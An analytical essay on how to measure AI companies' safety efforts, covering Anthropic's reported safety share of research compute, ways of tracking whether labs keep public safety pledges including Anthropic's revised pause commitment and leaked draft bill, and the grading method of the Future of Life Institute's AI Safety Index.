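Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports a much smaller number with a clearer meaning. Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of the compute that the company used for AI research and development went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la* (2026) lists alignment (getting models to act as their makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them) and evaluations among the work that counted as safety. For research carried out by AI agents, the safety share was 12%.

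Anthropic considers these figures conservative. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, writes that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also said some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

A single week is a small sample, and the amount of computing power used for research can change sharply from one week to the next. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units a day for research, of which 60 (6%) go to safety and 500 to one big training run. If the run finishes on Sunday and its chips then stand idle or go to customers, the safety share on Monday is 12%, even though the safety teams have changed nothing. A company could also choose a flattering week. There is no sign that Anthropic did, and 6% does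 not look like a flattering figure. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly and have outside evaluators monitor them, which would deal with most of this problem.

In the same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI's risks. Most readers would probably not guess 6% from that phrase. But "efforts" includes policy work and public reports, which use hardly any compute, so the phrase and the 6% figure can both be true. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the figure, which makes this comparison possible.

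### Six per cent of what?

Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute. To turn it into a share of all compute, multiply:

safety / total = (safety / research) × (research / total).

If research takes half of Anthropic's compute and serving customers takes the other half, 6% of research compute is 3% of the total. If research takes 80%, that 6% is 4.8% of the total.

People who repeat the figure can easily misstate what it is a share of. Within a day of the post, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" had gone to "safety monitoring". The post had given this range as the share of research compute used for safety research.

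Companies could settle the matter by publishing a full breakdown. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company do this regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and give an invented example. Their imaginary company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 4% on research with minimal benefit to capabilities, 4% on classifiers that watch for misuse, and 21% on serving customers (including 2% whose output feeds back into training). The last 7% is idle. If the research without much capability benefit is all safety research, this one company can truthfully report any of these shares:

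| What counts as safety | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4.0% |
| Safety research | All compute in use | 4.3% |
| Safety research | All research | 5.9% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All research and misuse classifiers | 11.1% |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, so two companies can be compared only when their figures are on the same basis. As a share of all compute, OpenAI's 20% came to about 2% by autumn 2025, and Anthropic's 6% is about 3% if research takes half of the compute. OpenAI's figure is also a promise, while Anthropic's is a measurement.

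### Research that also improves the product

Much safety research also makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is one of the alignment techniques OpenAI listed in its 2023 announcement. It also helps chatbots follow instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Fixing the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would likewise make the model both safer and easier to sell.

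Suppose a company's research is 4% pure safety work, 10% work that serves both safety and capability, and 86% pure capability work. Its safety share is 4% if the mixed work counts as capability, 14% if it counts as safety, and 9% if the company splits it evenly. The choice of rule affects the share more than any plausible year-to-year change in the company's behaviour.

Anthropic's rule is fairly strict. It counts work that helps safety and capability equally as capability work, but a project that mostly helps safety and helps capability a little can still count as safety work. Dean and Larsen would use a stricter rule, counting any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work. Under their rule, Anthropic's 6% would stay the same or fall.

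In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary of capability research is too fuzzy for any classification to be perfect. They would rather label harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. The most extreme version of this approach would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They note that this definition would be simple and very hard to cheat, but they reject it because it would give companies no room to spend their remaining compute on safety.

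If regulators or recruits reward a high safety share, cheating becomes a real worry. Managers will label more of their projects as safety work, and they may well believe the labels are accurate. Dean and Larsen expect this sort of drift even without deliberate deception. As a partial remedy, they suggest that companies publish descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random with each project's odds proportional to the compute it uses, and that an outside auditor verify the whole disclosure.

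They argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead. That is accurate enough for their purpose of verifying a big shift, such as a cut in capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, but much less useful for measuring safety research. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than a company's entire safety effort.

### Staff, spending and publications

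Other resources have the same problems, and companies publish less about them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, but that total does not show how many work on safety. Anthropic described a change in the number of safety staff in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others.

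A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's staff, and a larger share of its engineers. Moving existing staff to safety is a better signal of commitment than hiring new people, because it takes skilled people away from the teams that make models more capable. Without knowing how many people worked on safety before the moves, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has doubled its safety staff or increased it by a tenth.

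Headcounts also give every employee equal weight. The closest comparable figure for OpenAI is the roughly 25 people on the Superalignment team in May 2024, which leaves out safety staff elsewhere in the company. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had mattered more than the rest of the team in getting compute, and that after he left, nobody on the team had the standing to argue for its allocation.

Dollar figures are even rarer. The draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September described Anthropic's safety work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and said the company had to divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that the prospectus gave no amount. A rough estimate is possible only for compute. Anthropic spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent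 in all of 2025. If the July week was typical and research took half of all compute, safety research used more than $219 million of compute in those six months. Either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

OpenAI has published one precise sum, the $7.5 million it gave to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research. The grant helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind, but it does not show how much OpenAI spends on safety internally.

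Publication counts are the easiest measure to collect and probably the most misleading. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 50 posts from its alignment team, 39 from the team that stress-tests models for dangerous abilities and 35 from the interpretability team. Together they account for 124 of the 232 posts listed by team, or 53%, if no post appears under two teams. A reader going by these counts would think Anthropic was mainly a safety laboratory, but its compute figures suggest that safety's share is closer to one-sixteenth. Companies have commercial reasons to publish safety research and keep their capability research secret. Counts also give a short blog post the same weight as two years' work.

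### Whether more would help

A company that gives safety research a low share of its compute may still be giving it enough. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic says, and a team of thirty with enough chips for every experiment it can think of gains nothing from more. This argument was stronger when people had to design and run all the experiments. AI agents can now turn compute directly into research, and Anthropic's 12% figure for agent-run work suggests that safety projects can use a good deal of it.

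A large share of computing power also doesn't guarantee good research. The Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, despite its shortage of chips, and a team with ten times as many chips could have produced nothing useful. The important question is how much additional chips would improve the research. At OpenAI they would apparently have helped, since one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

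These numbers barely measure how much influence safety researchers have over decisions. A company could give them 20% of its compute and still launch every model over their objections, while another could give them 2% and a veto. Some of the largest sacrifices companies make for safety also use almost no compute. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, partly to improve alignment first. Anthropic is also testing a rule that keeps each new frontier model out of research on more capable successors for 14 days after training. The pretraining delay might raise safety's share of Anthropic's compute for a few weeks, because less compute would go to training, but that rise would be a poor measure of how much Anthropic gave up.

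How often a company refuses its safety teams' requests might be a better measure than the share of resources they receive. If managers refuse half of the safety teams' requests for compute and a tenth of everyone else's, that shows fairly directly what they do when safety competes with something else, whatever the total. Refusal rates are also hard to get. The public knows about the refusals at OpenAI only because people close to the team talked to a reporter.

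## Whether companies keep their safety promises

A company can easily hide how often it turns down its safety teams, but it has to make its promises in public to get any credit for them. Outsiders can then check the promises against what the company does. The usual method has five steps:

1. List the promises, with their dates and exact wording. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, keeps such a list and urges companies to distinguish binding commitments from plans.
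2. Turn each promise into a question with a yes or no answer. Nobody can check whether a company "tests its models responsibly", but anyone can ask whether people outside the company tested a model before its release.
3. Gather evidence, having decided which sources count. Companies' own publications are flattering, while leaks and news stories mostly concern famous companies.
4. Score each answer, ideally with two people working separately.
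5. Decide how to score a promise when there is no evidence either way.

The fifth step can reverse a ranking. Suppose two companies have each made 30 promises. Public evidence shows that Company A kept 12 and broke 3, but there is no evidence about the other 15. Company B kept 15 and broke 12, and there is no evidence about the other 3.

| Treatment of missing evidence | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
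| Count it as a broken promise | 40% | 50% |
| Leave it out | 80% | 56% |
| Count it as a kept promise | 90% | 60% |

The first rule encourages companies to publish more, but it penalizes a company that keeps its promises without publicizing it. The other two rules reward secrecy.

### The White House commitments

Fifteen AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people look for flaws in their models by attacking them, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to label AI-generated content, and to report publicly on what their models can do.

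*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. It uses only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. A company gets a point only if its publications show that it did what it promised, so it gets none if the researchers found no relevant publication.

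The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks, so most of them were possible to document. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must therefore have averaged about 54%.

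A lack of evidence also tells us least about weight security. A company that has built a tool for detecting its own AI-generated images will probably announce it, but a company with a good system for catching employees who steal model weights has reason to keep the details secret. Suppose half of all companies have each of these things, and no company claims one it lacks. If 90% of those with the detection tool would announce it, a company that announces nothing has only a 9% chance of having one. If 30% of those with the anti-theft system would describe it, a company that describes nothing still has a 41% chance of having one. Wang and colleagues scored both kinds of silence as zero. They also acknowledge that the weight security commitment suits some signatories badly because they mostly don't develop models.

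The six highest scorers were the six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. Membership may reflect a real interest in safety, but the members are also among the largest companies and can afford staff to write transparency reports. Membership may also have earned points directly, since two of the 30 indicators concern a forum or mechanism for sharing information.

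The scores measure public proof of compliance rather than compliance itself. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and scored close to zero on them. Wang and colleagues argue that counting only public proof is fair because each company decides what to disclose and so controls its own score. The scores are therefore a reasonable test of openness, but a company could raise its score by publishing more about its existing safety practices without improving them.

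A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did. A company that was already testing its models in 2022 gets the same point as one that started because of its promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done, partly so that outsiders can tell the difference.

### What the safety frameworks promise

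In an assessment published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the content of the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks. They checked each framework against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Low scores may be natural in such a young industry. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has identified yet.

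A company could score 100% on this assessment and ignore its framework, or score 8% and follow its framework completely. A low-scoring company may well keep its promises, because vague promises are easy to keep. If one company promises to "consider" a pause, it can keep that promise by holding a meeting. If another promises to stop training within a week of a failed test, it may break that promise the first time keeping it is difficult. A score based only on compliance would favor the first company. But if the strong promise would prevent ten accidents when kept, and the company keeps it 60% of the time, it prevents six on average, which is more than a weaker promise that is always kept but prevents only two.

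### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic ranked first based on a version of its framework that it replaced two months later. The new version dropped the industry's best-known pause pledge.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

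Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the pledge. Anthropic's announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, reaffirmed a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The company also disclosed four small lapses. In one, it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Few companies publish their own lapses, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so, but it responded to the missed deadline by extending it to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse.

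According to Anthropic (2026), version 2.2 narrowed one of the security standards in May 2025 so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic began applying the accompanying safeguards to its models the same month.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its safety policy without the pledge to pause development. Under the new terms, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

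Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had moved slowly, and the US government had come to care more about competitiveness. Some safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense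 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In place of the pledge, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also set public safety goals, which it does not regard as binding, and it grades its own progress on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal in October, almost three months early, by finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a newer plan, for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

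Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, the ninth version in less than three years. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say over Anthropic's board, request reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

In November the company chose to pause. Besides postponing training of its next model, it stopped the general release of new advanced ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly and said that no particular safety problem had prompted them. Because no promise required the pause, it is better evidence of his intentions than compliance would have been, but it also leaves outsiders with no commitment to hold him to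 next time.

In the essay announcing these steps, Amodei wrote that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The condition for stopping now depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas in 2023 it was that safeguards had fallen behind a model's capabilities, which outsiders could at least argue about.

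### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause near stated danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". Several of the seven reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter control of AI, so they may have judged the revisions harshly. The panel's finding also groups weakened pledges, which still leave something to enforce, with eliminated ones.

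OpenAI came closest to a public test of its thresholds when Astra crossed the "Critical" line for cyberattacks. It responded with a brief interruption and a partial release, which showed some restraint, but much less than most people would mean by a pause.

Competition is a problem for all four companies. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose five companies approach the same danger level, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If every pledge lapses once a rival releases a comparable model, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one company will release its model and the others will no longer be bound by their pledges.

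AI Lab Watch has proposed a better kind of conditional promise for steps that work only if everyone takes them. A company would commit to act if it got assurance that all other frontier developers would too, and would explain how those developers could provide it. Rivals and regulators could act on that explanation, whereas an exemption for when rivals go ahead only describes what will happen if they don't hold back.

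### Learning or retreat

Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chat programs, and it has presumably learned something in the three years since. A company that could never revise its policy would either make very weak promises or get stuck with bad ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, points out that the policy always allowed for revision. It even said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. GovAI thought it better for the company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour, though it worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse.

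But Karnofsky also concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it couldn't later abandon. That impression attracted recruits and goodwill that a policy advertised as provisional would not have. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. He expects the new policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but thinks the whole arrangement depends on trust because the company can change the policy at any time.

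Some of the reasons Anthropic gave justify the change better than others. Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to write better ones, or to pause when a test is inconclusive. A company also has good reason not to promise safeguards that no company can build alone. Pressure from rivals is a much weaker reason, because it was the main thing the pledge had to withstand, and a promise to pause is easy to keep when no rival is close behind.

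By Anthropic's account, it put the relevant safeguards in place whenever a model came close to a threshold. If so, it withdrew the pause pledge without ever breaking it. A scorer who recorded only kept and broken promises would miss this entirely. For anyone relying on a pledge, the useful quantity is

P(restraint) = P(pledge still in force when needed) × P(company obeys it, if in force).

If a company keeps 90% of the pledges it doesn't withdraw, but has a 50% chance of withdrawing each one before it matters, each pledge has only a 45% chance of being kept when it matters. The wording of OpenAI's 20% compute pledge left the company a similar way to avoid it.

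### Support for regulation, in public and in private

Company leaders also tell the public what laws they want, but their lobbyists may ask for something else. In June 2026, Anthropic stated that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers.

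Anthropic's draft bill would make frontier developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to independent evaluators. It would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by going to a federal judge, and only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm above the thresholds in California's 2025 statute. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

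Anthropic's June statement allowed for a strong federal law to override state law, so whether the company contradicted itself depends on how strong its draft bill is. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI also considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had proposed.

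Bullock defended the limits on blocking models by arguing that a president who disliked a company could abuse emergency shutdown powers. Anthropic had grounds for this fear, since the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts and, in June, forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But fear of the president explains only why Anthropic wanted a judge involved, not why it wanted to override state laws, which the president doesn't enforce.

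Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had long advocated into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company wanted. He promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in areas such as shutting models down (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the planned revision four days after the leak. By the end of November, Amodei was writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

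The draft is more informative than either public statement around it because Anthropic wrote it for a small audience. It may have been an opening offer, but companies usually open by asking for more than they expect to get, and the draft would be a modest opening offer on safety.

Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of safety advocates, included the draft and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in a list of nine criticisms of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, in which he agreed that the company could have handled the bill better but defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He also listed choices in which he said Anthropic had sacrificed far more, including its support for California's 2025 AI law when regulation was politically risky. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

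Comparisons like these make companies that say more easier to criticise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has stopped supporting chip export controls, which Amodei still favours. But no equivalent draft bill from OpenAI, Google or Meta has leaked, and if a company quietly opposes every bill, critics have no text to compare with its leaders' speeches.

### Samin's case against Anthropic's leaders

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argued in late 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given assurances they did not keep. His best-known example is an assurance that was never put in writing. Two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a similar conversation in October 2022, in which the plan was to build powerful models for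 research but release only the second-best. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors on most of the common tests.

Some Anthropic employees have replied that staying behind the frontier was a strategic priority at the time and never an explicit commitment. They may be right. Three people are unlikely to have misheard Amodei in the same way, but all three could have mistaken a statement of intent for a promise, and a founder raising money has little reason to correct that mistake.

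Amodei may also have changed his mind. He did not address Samin's example in his reply to Calvin, but he wrote that setting an example works much better from the frontier and that he had learned this repeatedly. That would be a fair reason both to drop the earlier plan and to tell the people who had invested because of it.

Samin's evidence about the written policy is stronger, because anyone can compare the versions. The first version promised to manage Anthropic's finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for each danger level before training models at the level below. The financial promise mattered because a company that can't afford to pause probably won't. Anthropic later removed both promises. Samin found that it acknowledged removing the testing promise only months afterwards, in a list of changes at the back of the policy, and never acknowledged removing the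 financial one. The public summary of revisions on Anthropic's website mentions neither removal.

Samin also accuses Anthropic of working to weaken SB 1047, a California safety bill that failed in 2024. Anthropic opposed penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm, won most of the amendments it asked for, and still didn't formally endorse the bill. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so the law should punish actual catastrophes instead. That argument is reasonable for ordinary products but much weaker for a catastrophe that might leave nobody to sue.

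Samin's broadest argument is that when Anthropic's leaders changed their minds, they consistently made the company less cautious. If they were simply learning, some of the changes should have made it more cautious. If six changes were each equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six reducing caution would be 1 in 64. The calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is, because Samin chose which changes to count. A first policy written before anyone knew what following it would require is also likely to be too strict. Since Samin described this pattern, Anthropic has accepted resident evaluators, given its trust a say in outside reviews and held back models at its own expense, so the pattern is now less clear.

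## Scorecards that grade whole companies

Samin chose which of Anthropic's changes to count, and a critic of OpenAI or Google could draw up an equally damning list. A scorecard reduces this problem by applying the same criteria to every company. The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, published this fourth edition in July 2026. It used evidence up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the releases that OpenAI and Anthropic cancelled or paused in the autumn.

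The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety. It hopes that making companies' practices visible and comparable will put reputational pressure on them. It therefore wants a grade the public can understand, based on indicators that stay mostly the same from one edition to the next.

### How the institute arrives at a grade

The institute's staff gathered public evidence on each indicator and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. The staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets for seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain.

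The institute wanted the experts to use their own judgement about what matters most, so it set no fixed weights within a domain and did not require them to grade each indicator separately. It acknowledges that this makes the grading less consistent. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so all nine companies could get an A, or none could.

A company's score in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. This method can give some experts much more influence than others. If two experts graded existential safety and seven graded information sharing, each existential safety grade would make up 1/12 of a company's overall score, and each information sharing grade 1/42.

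These are the results for the four highest-ranked companies:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Average of the six letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.05 |
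| Published overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

Z.ai came fifth with 0.88, followed by Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33).

The row of letter averages is a recalculation. An A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. Anthropic's letters therefore average

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55.

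The published score is 2.66 because the institute averaged the underlying numbers, not the rounded letter grades. Each of the nine companies has a published score higher than the average of its letter grades. Rounding to the nearest letter would probably have raised some companies' averages and lowered others, so the institute seems to have rounded every score down.

Rounding down also explains OpenAI's overall grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 earns a C, which is the grade in the report's table and the one Axios reported. The report's text lists a C+ for the same score, probably by mistake. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its grade fell according to the table, but its score may have fallen only slightly. If three experts graded each domain, and one had raised a single OpenAI grade from C+ to B-, the overall score would have risen by 0.4/18, or about 0.02, which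 is roughly enough to keep the C+.

### Where Anthropic's lead comes from

Anthropic scored 0.38 points higher than OpenAI overall, but both got a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. In the three domains closest to catastrophic risk (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety), Anthropic's letter grades average 2.10 and OpenAI's 1.97, a gap of 0.13. In the other three domains, the gap is 0.77.

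Some readers would count governance as a fourth domain that bears on catastrophe, since it affects who can stop a dangerous launch. Adding it widens Anthropic's lead from 0.13 to 0.35, so the size of the lead depends heavily on which domains a reader includes.

Anthropic's first place is more secure. The letter grades hide small differences, but the institute reports that Anthropic scored highest in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI did. OpenAI would rank first only if risk assessment counted for far more than everything else. Still, Anthropic's lead on existential safety means little when the best grade is a D+, and one expert called its plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

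### Leaders, models and paperwork

The institute grades companies, and most of its indicators have little to do with the people who run them. Here is a rough sorting of all 37:

| What the indicator mainly describes | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Models' results on standard tests | 4 | Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark |
| Documents, disclosures and signatures | 15 | Safety frameworks, published system prompts |
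| Safety work and its results | 13 | Outside testing before release, watermarking, response to incidents |
| Leaders' words and choices, and limits on their power | 5 | Warnings about extreme risk, lobbying, company structure |

Some indicators could go in a different row, but no reasonable sorting would put most of them in the last one.

The indicator most directly about leaders measures whether they acknowledge catastrophic risks in public. A leader who gives frequent, specific warnings scores well on it, even though giving warnings takes little effort. The indicator also works poorly for companies whose leaders disagree. The grading sheet for Google DeepMind quotes Hassabis comparing AI's risks to climate change. It also quotes Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, telling a 2025 summit that "The biggest risk could be missing out." The experts noticed the same divergence between Hassabis's message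 and Google's lobbying, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". Google DeepMind's B- for information sharing reflects both men's statements and nine other indicators, so it is a poor guide to either man.

Test results are better evidence of a company's engineering than of its leaders' willingness to make sacrifices. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for current harms, well above Meta's D-, and the experts said Alibaba's test results were better than they had expected. One expert called passing these tests "basic functionality".

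The same domain also counts publicly reported incidents, which puts popular companies at a disadvantage. If two chatbots are equally dangerous per user but one has a hundred times as many users, that one will have about a hundred times as many incidents and probably most of the lawsuits. The domain is still a useful check on the paperwork, because a company can't improve its record of real harm by publishing another policy.

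### Telling a gap from noise

Anthropic's lead of 0.38 could reflect a real difference between the companies or the tastes of the people who graded them. The usual way to tell is to see how much the experts disagree about the gap. For each expert, subtract OpenAI's grade from Anthropic's, and let s be the standard deviation of these differences. With n experts, the standard error of the average gap in a domain is

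standard error = s / √n.

A gap smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance, and with so few experts the threshold should be somewhat higher.

Readers can't do this calculation, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential and does not say who graded which domain. Suppose, for illustration, that four experts grade each domain and s is 0.7. If their disagreements in one domain are unrelated to those in the others, averaging over six domains cuts the standard error to 0.7/√24, or 0.14. Anthropic's lead would then be 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference.

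But the same four people may grade every domain, with one admiring Anthropic throughout and another distrusting it. Averaging over the domains then doesn't cancel out their leanings, so the standard error stays at 0.35 and the lead is only 1.1 standard errors.

A harsh expert skews comparisons between companies less than one who favors certain companies, because harshness lowers all nine companies' grades together. But harshness does distort comparisons between domains. The institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain, which is probably right given how low the grades are, but its graders may also have been stricter than those in other domains.

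The institute may have good reasons for confidentiality. Academics who need access to a company's models might grade it less frankly if the company could see their grades, and with only seven experts, removing the names might not hide who gave which grade. The institute could publish the number of experts and the standard deviation of the Anthropic–OpenAI gap for each domain, along with how strongly experts' leanings carry over from one domain to another. This would reveal much less about individuals than publishing their grades, and readers could still estimate the noise.

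In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places they had held in the previous edition, and they kept them again in July 2026. This offers some reassurance that the grades are not pure noise, which would have shuffled the top three. But a lasting bias would have left them in place, and the panel was largely unchanged, as were 35 of the 37 indicators. All the experts also work from the same grading sheets, so a mistake in a sheet could mislead them all without causing any disagreement.

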